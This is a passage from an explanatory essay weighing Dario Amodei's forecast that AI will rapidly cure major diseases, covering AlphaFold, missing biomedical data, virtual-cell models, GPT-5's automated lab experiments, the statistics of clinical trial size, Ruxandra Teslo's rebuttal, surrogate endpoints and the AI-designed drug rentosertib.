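Researchers had also run an independent test, called CASP, every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes have been measured but not yet published, and give each team only the order of the amino acids. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The organisers regarded a score of 90 as about as accurate as an experiment, and AlphaFold 2 was the first program to reach it, as the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project notes. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4.

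AlphaFold2 compared each protein with related ones in other species and looked for pairs of positions that had changed together during evolution, which suggests that they touch. A neural network trained on the archive then used this evidence to predict the protein's shape, with a confidence score for each part. The system did not simulate the forces between atoms.

In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all human proteins, and a year later for more than 200 million proteins from all kinds of organisms. The predictions were rated confident for 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, while decades of experiments had covered 17 percent. Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

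Programs fail to predict the structure of some proteins partly because those proteins have no single structure. Cancer Research UK (2026) points out that even AlphaFold 3 cannot predict the structure of c-Myc, a protein that helps drive many cancers. Long stretches of c-Myc have no fixed shape until it binds to another protein.

AlphaFold has also led to more laboratory work. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared proteins with good AlphaFold2 predictions to those without, using a sample of 530,495 proteins. Where usable predictions covered the whole protein, scientists deposited 41 percent more experimental structures than they otherwise would have. But the extra work went mostly to proteins close to what biologists already knew. A tool that makes some experiments easier can draw researchers away from harder questions, which matters if the next major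 technique depends on something as obscure as the CRISPR repeats were in 1987.

Patients have yet to benefit much from AlphaFold. Chatomics' *AI in pharma* (2026) identifies no clinical success that happened because of it. Five years is too short to develop most drugs, so this absence is weak evidence about AlphaFold's eventual value, but it is consistent with Hudson's objection that protein folding was never the slowest step in making a medicine.

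### Three problems without a data bank

Amodei's list of cures includes several problems that lack the conditions AlphaFold had.

| Problem | Data to learn from | Required output | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 240,000 measured shapes in one format | The position of each part | Comparison with a new measurement |
| Metastasis, the spread of cancer | Few tumours with samples from several places and times | Could be a drug, a cell therapy or a combination | Months or years without new tumours |
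| Alzheimer's disease | Very little brain tissue from living patients | Unclear, since scientists disagree about the causes | Years of tests of memory and daily life |
| Ageing | Few people with detailed measurements over decades | Unclear, since no measure of biological age has general acceptance | Length of life, or a marker that predicts it |

Metastasis is hard to record because the important events happen before doctors know where to look, and they don't sample apparently healthy lungs in case cancer spreads there. For Alzheimer's disease, scans and blood tests can now detect some of the proteins that build up in the brain. But drugs that clear one of them, amyloid, have slowed patients' decline only modestly, so even a perfect amyloid drug designed by a program might not stop the decline.

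Experiments on ageing are especially slow. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of primate lifespan. He thinks medicine will eventually be limited by people's ability to gather useful observations as well as by intelligence.

Researchers can still isolate smaller problems that meet the conditions. For instance, they have large libraries of compounds known to be safe or harmful, so a specialised model can learn to predict whether a new compound will be toxic. They could use such models to rule out many toxic candidates for Alzheimer's drugs without knowing what causes the disease.

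### Virtual cells

A virtual cell would apply AlphaFold's approach to a whole cell. Greka, in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, describes the task as predicting how human cells will respond to any disturbance that causes disease. If a model could do this reliably, a scientist could simulate switching off a gene and see the result in seconds. She would not need a complete explanation of how the cell works, just as Jumper's team did not need a complete explanation of how proteins fold. The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* defends aiming for good predictions first and letting understanding follow.

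No laboratory can test every possible disturbance to a cell. People have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs, and disturbing the same pair may have different effects in a liver cell and a neuron. A useful model therefore has to predict the effects of combinations that nobody has tried.

In a 2025 *Nature Methods* study, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested whether existing models could do this (covered in Ars Technica's *Some AI tools don’t understand biology yet*, 2025). They used data from an experiment in which other scientists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes, in human leukaemia cells. The researchers gave the models the results for the single genes and half the pairs, and had them predict the other half. They compared these predictions with those of a simple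 rule that combines the two genes' separate effects. If one gene doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase. None of the seven deep-learning models did better than this rule.

More data may change that. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its 2025 model, State, on more than 100 million cells that scientists had disturbed in some way. But these came from only about 70 cell lines, and cells that have lived in dishes for decades can behave very differently from cells in a patient. The Human Cell Atlas, the subject of KFF's *Can AI Find the Cure?* (2026), covers far more kinds of cell. Thousands of scientists are using AI to map every type in the human body. The atlas will be an excellent reference, but it maps cells as they are and does not show how each would respond to a drug.

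Models of this kind have already produced useful leads. In October 2025, Google and Yale University reported that a model trained on data from single cells had screened more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only if a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. In the laboratory, the combination raised the relevant marker by about 50 percent in a type of cell the model had not been trained on. One success doesn't show how often such predictions fail.

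### Javorsky's case against waiting for more intelligence

If medical progress is held back by a lack of data, building more intelligent AI may be the wrong priority. Emilia Javorsky, a doctor at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues this in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026). She believes that poor data, bad incentives and a failure to coordinate hold back cancer research more than a lack of intelligence does. She is enthusiastic about existing AI, and IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) reports that she meant the essay partly as a source of optimism.

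She also argues that the existing data are flawed as well as incomplete. Hospitals keep electronic records largely for billing, and by some estimates scientists cannot reproduce up to 70 percent of biomedical findings. An AI trained on the published literature would learn its errors too.

Javorsky's example of the incentive problem is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in the laboratory in 2020. Patients still can't get it. She blames the market, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, so companies can't earn much from them. She is right about the market, but many antibiotics that kill bacteria in mice fail in people, so halicin might not have reached patients even with generous funding.

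Sharing data is a coordination problem because everyone would gain from it, but each institution has reasons not to share its own. The United States has no national collection that links cancer patients' genes, scans and outcomes. Javorsky wants the government to build one. She also wants funders to require electronic laboratory notebooks and reward scientists who report failed experiments. Her wider plan is to scale up AI tools that already work, invest in promising areas such as early detection, and remove ten obstacles, including poor animal tests and outdated regulation.

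Some of her evidence is weak. She writes that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days by some estimates, yet cures have not kept pace. That figure comes from a 2011 projection, and publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean that thinking has improved. She also describes cancer deaths and new drug approvals as largely flat, but cancer death rates have long been falling and approvals have picked up since about 2010. She claims that computers covering the Earth would need the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week, but this applies only to simulation from basic physics. AlphaFold avoided that kind of calculation for proteins.

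Her point about animals is much stronger. She says that 97 percent of cancer cures in mice fail in people, which is a problem of predictive validity. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate drugs, ten would work in people. A mouse test that passed eight of those ten and 20 percent of the 990 useless drugs would send 206 into trials, where 198, or 96 percent, would fail. If a better test passed only 5 percent of the useless drugs, the same eight would succeed, but companies would run only about 58 trials, little more than a quarter as many. If AI instead supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, and the mouse test did not improve, companies would have to run 2,060 trials to find 80 cures.

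Javorsky's preferred replacements for mice include organoids, small clumps of human tissue that grow in a dish and imitate an organ. AI could help design and interpret tests that use these replacements, but researchers would still have to check the tests against results in people.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of this in *F Cancer*. He also objects to the idea that technology alone will solve the problem, but he thinks medicine will need deeper forms of AI as well as reform. Amodei would instead object that someone has to think of the better test, and he believes AI will be extremely good at that.

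### Agents at the bench

Amodei's virtual biologist would address the shortage of data by choosing better experiments and inventing better instruments. An article in Semafor predicts that future treatments will come from computers that find patterns in vast new sets of measurements, while humanoid robots with dexterous hands take over more of the laboratory work.

The clearest test so far of an AI directing an automated laboratory was reported in February 2026 by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein. The robots made the protein in a liquid mixture containing the working parts of cells, without using living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of recipes, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost was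 $422 a gram, 40 percent below the previous best of $698.

The 40 percent saving is useful, and it came from far more trials than a person could do by hand. But like protein folding, the task had a clear target and a quick test, since the reactions finish within hours. Statistical programs can also search for better recipes, so a specialised tool might have found part of the saving. The result also applies to one protein in one kind of mixture.

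An experiment by OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio is better evidence for Amodei's view that AI can invent techniques. In December 2025 they reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method of joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria, so that the same amount of DNA yielded 79 times as many successful copies. One of its ideas was to add two proteins that help strands of DNA pair up. Human scientists carried out the experiments and reported the results, but did not suggest improvements.

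GPT-5 needed broad knowledge for this, but not much autonomy. It proposed changes and people tried them, so a scientist could have worked with it in the same way through an ordinary chatbot conversation. When a robot did part of the work, GPT-5's changes improved the results by a similar factor, but the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as a person did.

Kimmel told Transformer that robots do well in factories because they can repeat the same motions, whereas laboratory work requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Robots are already good at moving liquid between standard plates, which is close to factory work. It is much harder for them to handle a wriggling newborn mouse, or to sense from slight resistance that an electrode is in the wrong place.

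People can do the lab work in the meantime, but not on the scale Amodei's forecast would require. If a million agents each needed one day of bench work a week, they would keep 200,000 technicians busy full time. With too few technicians, progress would depend less on the number of agents than on how well they chose their experiments.

### What an agent could and could not supply

Agents would help most where the work is varied and mostly digital. For many old datasets, somebody has to read the original papers, work out what each column means and write a program to convert the data. At Nimbus Therapeutics, the drug company that Kazimi runs, coding agents rewrote and extended a large program for comparing the shapes of molecules in about a week, a job he says might once have taken months. A biologist could direct each job herself, but with thousands of datasets to clean, she would soon want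 agents that worked on their own.

Even a general model that only answered questions could also suggest approaches nobody has thought to try, as GPT-5 did with the two proteins. A specialised model is enough for well-defined predictions, such as toxicity, once the data exist.

Cheaper measurement often requires neither. Mahajan describes Plasmidsaurus, a company that checks small rings of DNA for other laboratories at $15 each, so that researchers don't waste months on faulty material. Its founder had learned to use a new kind of sequencing machine better than almost anyone else, and used that skill to offer the service at a low price.

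The long studies that Javorsky and Simo want depend even less on AI. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky gave UK Biobank as a model. It has followed 500,000 people for about two decades, collecting scans and thousands of measurements per person, and researchers now use fairly ordinary AI on its data to predict Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear. A study like this needs public money, volunteers and rules for sharing the results. If one began when powerful AI arrived, it would have at most ten years of data by the end of Amodei's decade, about half of what UK Biobank already has. For diseases that develop slowly, governments could make a future AI more useful by starting to collect data now than by waiting to use it to decide what to collect.

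## Clinical trials and approval

Researchers still have to test each treatment in patients, however good laboratory data become. Trials and review now take ten and a half years on average, but Amodei doesn't expect them to stay that slow. He attributes much of the delay, "though by no means all", to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to determine whether it does more good than harm. He therefore thinks a much better drug could complete trials and review in about a year.

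The subject came up again in his 2026 interview with Patel, while they were discussing how soon new drugs could pay for more computing power. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made that point in his essay, and that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". He also said he worried more about drug approval than about laws against chatbots, and that regulators might not need all of their current system for drugs whose benefits are obvious. He doubted that regulators could block these drugs for long in rich countries, where companies could make a lot of money from them.

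In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that the FDA and its European counterpart decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses to try and whether the drug is toxic, so companies could avoid testing it on several species of animal. It might also help to validate biomarkers, develop surrogate endpoints and create "synthetic control arms", which replace some of the untreated patients in a trial with data about similar people. Amodei also wants more flexible routes to accelerated approval, because he expects many very effective treatments to appear with little warning.

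### Why weak drugs need large trials

Amodei is right about the statistics. If a trial compares the average result in two equal groups, the number of patients it needs in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much patients differ from one another. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm from a useless drug at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Suppose patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points. A drug that improves the average score by 1.6 points has a d of 0.2, and its trial needs 392 patients per group. A drug that improves it by 6.4 points has a d of 0.8 and needs only 25.

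In a trial that measures survival, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. Researchers need to observe about

E = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

deaths, where HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate among treated patients divided by the rate in the comparison group. The table applies this to a cancer that kills half of untreated patients within a year.

| | Weak drug | Strong drug |
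|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Deaths needed | 630 | 22 |
| Patients in the trial | 1,000 | 100 |
| Time to enrol them at 20 a month | 50 months | 5 months |
| Follow-up needed if all started together | 19 months | 7 months |

Enrolment and follow-up overlap in practice, but the strong drug still saves years, mostly because doctors have fewer patients to find.

Imatinib, a pill for one kind of leukaemia, is a real example of a drug this strong. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA reviewed it in under three months and approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. That is more than three times as fast as the average drug, though much slower than Amodei's one year. It would still be fast enough for his forecast, which allows about five and a half years per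 drug if ten times as many projects start. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact one-year figure than on how many of the promised drugs would resemble imatinib.

### Waits that a strong drug doesn't shorten

A strong drug reduces the number of deaths or other events that researchers need to observe, but it doesn't make those events happen sooner. This matters most for prevention. A growth in the bowel typically takes about ten years to become cancer. Even if a pill stopped all new growths from forming, the treated and untreated groups would have similar cancer rates for years if it did nothing to existing growths. Amodei writes that he is perhaps most excited about drugs that attack cancer in its earliest stages, but these could be among the slowest to test.

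Trials also have to be large and long enough to detect side effects. A trial with 25 treated patients has a 78 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred (0.99^25). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand side effect even once, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people. In the 1990s, American, European and Japanese regulators adopted a guideline for drugs that people take for years to treat conditions that aren't life-threatening. The regulators ask companies to give such a drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including at least 100 for a full year. Under that guideline, a pill for high blood pressure could not be tested and approved within one year, however well it worked.

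Some harms take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The company said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. AI may well design safer molecules, but doctors would still need time to confirm that they don't cause slow harms of this kind.

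Finding patients also takes time. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that recruiting patients delays up to 80 percent of trials. The deal is with ICON, which runs trials for drug makers and will give Claude to 40,200 staff. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) summarises a review by Marc Raynaud and colleagues, which describes AI tools that could help recruit participants and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. Raynaud and colleagues add that people must validate and oversee these tools before anyone trusts the promised savings.

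Strong drugs would also make enrolment easier, because their trials need fewer patients. Ten trials of a drug with an effect size of 0.8 need fewer patients in total than one trial of a drug with an effect size of 0.2. But if AI produced ten times as many drugs of ordinary strength, companies would compete for the same patients, and enrolment would probably slow.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Amodei's main evidence for fast approval is the mRNA vaccines. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines for emergency use that December. It did not fully approve Pfizer's vaccine until August 2021.

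The vaccines partly fit Amodei's argument, because they worked extremely well. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants, and 170 of them had caught Covid-19 when the company analysed the results, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. But the trial was also fast because the virus was widespread. If infections had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have had to wait about ten times as long for the same number of cases, or recruit ten times as many people. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. Few of the treatments on his list would have all these advantages.

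Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Nearly all of the next eleven months went to testing and manufacturing, so better design could have saved almost no time.

Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months. Earlier approval would have saved many lives, but two months after its first injection, Moderna had reported the key antibody results from only eight volunteers. Antibodies would also have been a risky basis for a decision. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac produced antibodies in early trials, but its large trial in 2021 found it only 48 percent effective.

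Even the large trials of mRNA vaccines missed a rare side effect, inflammation of the heart, which occurs in roughly one in 10,000 young men. Doctors discovered it only after vaccinating millions of people. The benefits still greatly outweighed this risk for most people during the pandemic, but regulators would have less reason to accept unknown risks of this size in a drug for a mild illness.

### Teslo's reply

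*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, by Ruxandra Teslo, is the fullest answer to Amodei. Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, was responding to the interview with Patel. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although Patel suggests it in the transcript. The error doesn't affect her argument, because Amodei's essay gives the same figure.

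Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. The chance of success depends on the drug, but speed depends on how quickly a company can recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfy unclear rules and ship refrigerated vials, and on how long patients' bodies take to respond. If AI raised the success rate to 90 percent, companies would waste far less money on failures, but each trial could take as long as before. She compares trials to housing in London, where architects know how to design homes but planning rules and local opposition stop builders from building them.

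Teslo doubts that researchers could become certain enough about a drug to make its trial a formality unless they first ran many more trials. Large phase 3 trials mainly validate a drug, while researchers use small early trials to learn what it does in the human body and how the disease responds. Today's AI models learn mostly from cell and animal data. Improving them requires human data from trials, so slow trials would also slow that improvement.

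Amodei partly accepts this. His essay allows for "a few tries" in people, and he hopes better animal and cell models will reduce the number. The length of each try then matters a lot. If a cure needed three rounds of trials, each building on the last, the trials would take three years at one year per round, but nine years, nearly the whole decade, at three years per round.

Teslo and Amodei are partly talking about different things, since she is discussing how likely a drug is to work and he is discussing how well it works. Both formulas for the size of a trial include the size of the drug's effect, but neither includes the company's confidence in the drug. A drug that was certain to lengthen life by one week would still need an enormous trial to prove it, so Teslo is right that reliable drugs wouldn't automatically mean fast trials. But the size of the effect strongly affects how many patients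 a company has to recruit, and recruitment is one of the delays she lists. She acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and that such drugs can qualify for faster review. She considers these cases too rare to be a general solution, while Amodei expects AI to make them common.

### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it. When they remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as women do, and its response to a drug predicts theirs. About 84 percent of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage trials, which suggests that good candidates aren't enough to get companies to develop drugs.

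She blames the trial endpoint, because companies have had to show that a drug prevents fractures. Fractures are fairly rare and depend on falls and age as well as bone strength. A phase 3 trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

The formula for survival trials gives a similar answer for fractures. Suppose 2 percent of women in the comparison group break a bone each year. A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 needs 630 fractures, which would take 10,000 women about three and a half years. A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.3 needs 22, which 1,700 women would have in about a year if the drug worked from the first day. So the osteoporosis case is strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, but it doesn't refute Amodei's claim about drugs with very large effects.

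However, osteoporosis also shows how success makes later trials harder. Because good drugs already exist, doctors can't ethically give a placebo to women at high risk of a fracture, so a trial may have to compare a new drug with an old one. Suppose the old drug cuts the yearly risk of a fracture from 2 percent to 1 percent and the new one cuts it to 0.5 percent. A one-year trial would need 1,300 women to prove that the new drug is better than a placebo, but 8,700 to prove that it is better than the old drug. If AI produced one excellent treatment after another for the same disease, each would need a larger trial than the one before.

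Long trials also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams. The FDA accepted surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. The economists estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent, partly because the company could sell it for longer before the patent expired. Teslo expects that with AI, too, money would flow to diseases with quick endpoints and slow ones would fall behind, with ageing as the extreme case. Cheap generic drugs probably discourage investment in osteoporosis too, so trial costs may not fully explain its neglect.

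### Responses from the drug industry

People who run trials raised similar objections in November 2026, when Amodei's video for investors described four major diseases as relics of the past within a decade. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly replied on X that this would be amazing but was unlikely. In his post, reproduced in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that most of biology is still unmapped and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that it determines how long everything takes. Ricks is excited about AI but expects steady, incremental progress.

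Marcus collected several similar replies. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in medicine, called the ten-year goal impossible. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks a realistic aim is to make advanced cancer a chronic disease that people live with, as HIV has become.

Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS". Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies, which analysed 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a viable drug on its own. This is a reason to doubt the discovery tools Vertex tried, but it is weak evidence about how long trials would take if AI did discover excellent drugs.

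On 4 December, *MIT Technology Review* also called the timetable impossible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine argued that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. That average alone doesn't prove the timetable impossible, since seven years is less than ten and an exceptional drug may be faster. But it would leave AI less than three years to discover the cures, and nearly all of them would have to succeed on the first attempt. Companies would then have to manufacture them for hundreds of millions of patients.

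In the same article, Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, said his company already uses AI "for everything", including summarising thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. The company wants twice as many of its promising drugs to get through late-stage trials successfully. Boshoff said AI was already helping, but gradually.

These executives know far more about running trials than Amodei does, and their scepticism deserves weight. But most of their evidence concerns drugs like today's, whereas Amodei's forecast is about what happens when drugs are much better. None of them discusses how quickly a drug as effective as imatinib could get through trials. Their objections are more convincing against the video's ten-year deadline, which counts from now, than against the essay's claim about the years after powerful AI arrives.

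### Surrogate endpoints

For slow diseases, the most useful reform would be for regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints. In December, the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis drug trials for postmenopausal women at risk. The evidence came from 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 patients, according to the University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. Researchers used the trials to check whether drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures.

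Osteoporosis drug trials can now be much smaller, because every patient's bone density provides information, while only a few patients in a hundred break a bone each year. They will also be shorter, but the accepted measure is the change in bone density over 24 months, according to Epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026). That period alone is twice as long as Amodei allows for developing a drug from start to finish.

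The project took twelve years. *Proxy Praxis*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes the delay to three main causes: different companies held the old trial data, few people had an incentive to pay for an endpoint that any competitor could use, and the FDA's procedure was cumbersome. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to complete that procedure. The statistical method was a fairly ordinary form of regression, so a more intelligent analyst would not have saved much time. AI could have helped to put the data into a common format, but only after the companies agreed to share them.

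Surrogates may be harder to test for other diseases. The researchers could test bone density because they had dozens of trials in which drugs had prevented fractures. If no drug has ever worked well against a disease, there are no such trials to draw on, and somebody has to run at least a few long ones first. AI might find a marker that predicts who will become ill, but changing that marker might not keep people well.

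A drug can improve a surrogate measure, such as bone density, without helping patients. In an osteoporosis trial that ended in 1990, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35 percent over four years. It did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had more fractures elsewhere, apparently because the new bone was weak. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density* (2025) concludes that hip density is a good guide to whether drugs prevent fractures, including drugs with different mechanisms. But Amodei expects AI to invent entirely new kinds of treatment, and the less a treatment resembles earlier ones, the less doctors can rely on a surrogate validated on them.

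### Starting early trials sooner

Teslo also wants to speed up the small early trials from which researchers learn most. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of these trials, and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, an ethics board reviews the trial, and the sponsor must also submit an Investigational New Drug application (IND) to the FDA before anyone takes the drug. Teslo proposes that the FDA accept notification for most first trials of conventional drugs and keep closer control of trials of riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies.

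Industry leaders have said informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, though this is weak evidence. A faster start would take only months off a ten-year process, but it could matter more for learning from one trial to the next. If an early trial takes 6 months to set up and 12 to run, researchers can complete six rounds in a decade, each building on the last. Halving the set-up time would let them complete eight.

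The FDA has begun to speed up clinical development. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), published in June, sets out changes from the first application to the final trials. In September the agency launched one of them, a pilot that pairs drug makers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner. The pilot is part of a programme called "Operation Trialblazer" (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Companies can submit their applications in parts as they finish them, according to *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

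The pilot does not go as far as the Australian system, because companies still apply to the FDA. In RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, Kyle Diamantas, the FDA's acting head, reports considerable public interest. It is too early to know how much time the pilot saves.

### Which changes depend on AI

Several of the proposed changes would have been worth making without AI, and most of the others need only specialised tools.

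| Change | What it would shorten | The part AI plays |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoints | The wait for outcomes | It can suggest markers, but bone density needed only ordinary statistics |
| Notification or faster review for early trials | The wait before the first dose | None |
| Synthetic control arms | Enrolment | Specialised models can predict how patients would fare without the drug |
| Computer predictions of toxicity and dose | Animal tests and early trials | Specialised models are essential |
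| Automated paperwork and patient matching | Preparation and enrolment | General language models are useful, with staff in charge |
| Faster approval for very strong drugs | Later trials and review | None in changing the rules, though AI may be needed to find the drugs |

Synthetic control arms, which compare treated patients with people in existing records, are one reform that works best with strong drugs. Without random assignment, the two groups may differ in ways that nobody has measured. If this creates a false difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it could account for half of an apparent effect of 0.2, but only an eighth of an apparent effect of 0.8.

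General agents could help most with paperwork and coordination. An agent could draft an application, answer a regulator's questions overnight and search the records of a thousand hospitals for suitable patients, with less supervision than a set of separate tools would need. Teslo agrees that AI can already help with such tasks but thinks the savings will be small unless regulators also change their rules. Agents can't change those rules, though they could help officials draft better ones. Agents could also slow approvals if they sent the FDA ten times as many applications and its staff had to read them all the way they do now.

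Agents might contribute more by discovering the strong drugs on which Amodei's argument depends. People can find such drugs without AI, as chemists in Switzerland did when they developed imatinib in the 1990s. Imatinib worked so well because they aimed it at a protein that causes the leukaemia it treats. They knew which protein to choose because other scientists had spent some thirty years tracing the disease to a single abnormal gene. Most cancers have no single cause, so even a brilliant designer of molecules might not find an equally effective drug for them.

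## What specialised models and general agents have done so far

Imatinib was developed without AI, but companies have since used both specialised models and general agents to develop medicines. It helps to compare them by asking which parts of each result the other kind of system could not have produced. The difference may be in breadth, autonomy or both.

| Case | System | Who chose the problem | Who ran the experiments | Stage reached |
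|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs | Specialised models | Insilico Medicine's scientists | Insilico, contract laboratories and hospitals | Phase 3 |
| Isomorphic Labs' drug candidates | Specialised models, with some agents | Isomorphic and its partners | Isomorphic and its partners | Tests before human trials |
| Google's AI co-scientist | A general model in several roles | University scientists | The same scientists | Bacteria, cells and miniature livers |
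| A CRISPR-like enzyme system | About 950 general agents | Anthropic | The search used existing databases | A system with no known function |
| Mithril Medicine's muscular dystrophy treatment | A general model assisting one founder | The founder | 11 outside laboratories | Mice |
| Enveda's document checker | A general model in a set workflow | Enveda | Staff checked the results | A test on four manufacturing records |

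### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib is the strongest result so far for specialised models. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it.

Insilico used separate programs for the first two steps of drug discovery. One searched gene data and published papers for proteins that might drive the scarring, and ranked one called TNIK highly. The other generated molecules that might block TNIK. The company's chemists made fewer than 80 of these molecules and had a candidate about 18 months after the project began in 2019. People chose the disease, picked TNIK from the list and decided which molecules to make.

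Cancer researchers had already studied the protein TNIK and made molecules that block it, so the software's contribution was to connect it with lung scarring and help design a better molecule. A general model trained on the same papers might make that connection today, but no general model was good enough in 2019.

In the phase 2a trial, doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. They also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the 17 who took the placebo (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but with so few patients the margin of error is roughly 130 either way, so the drug may help a great deal or not at all.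 Some patients stopped taking it because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its phase 3 trial. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Each patient will take part for 52 weeks, and the endpoint is the yearly decline in lung capacity. If half the patients get the drug, the trial is big enough to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is closer to the weak depression drug in the earlier example (0.2) than to the strong one (0.8), so Insilico does not seem to be counting on an effect as large as imatinib's.

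Rentosertib has moved through trials only a little faster than usual. Insilico gave it to the first volunteer in November 2021 and took just under five years to reach phase 3, compared with an average of 5.9 years for phases 1 and 2. If enrolment takes a year, the last patient would finish in autumn 2028, and a review of average length would end around the start of 2030, more than ten years after the project began. The drug shows that specialised tools with little breadth and no autonomy can take a new drug into late trials, but not that they can find the very effective drugs that Amodei expects to shorten those trials.

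### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

By August 2026 no regulator had approved a drug that AI discovered, and none appears to have done so since. In November, *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026) still described rentosertib as unapproved. But whether the count is zero depends on what "discovered" means.

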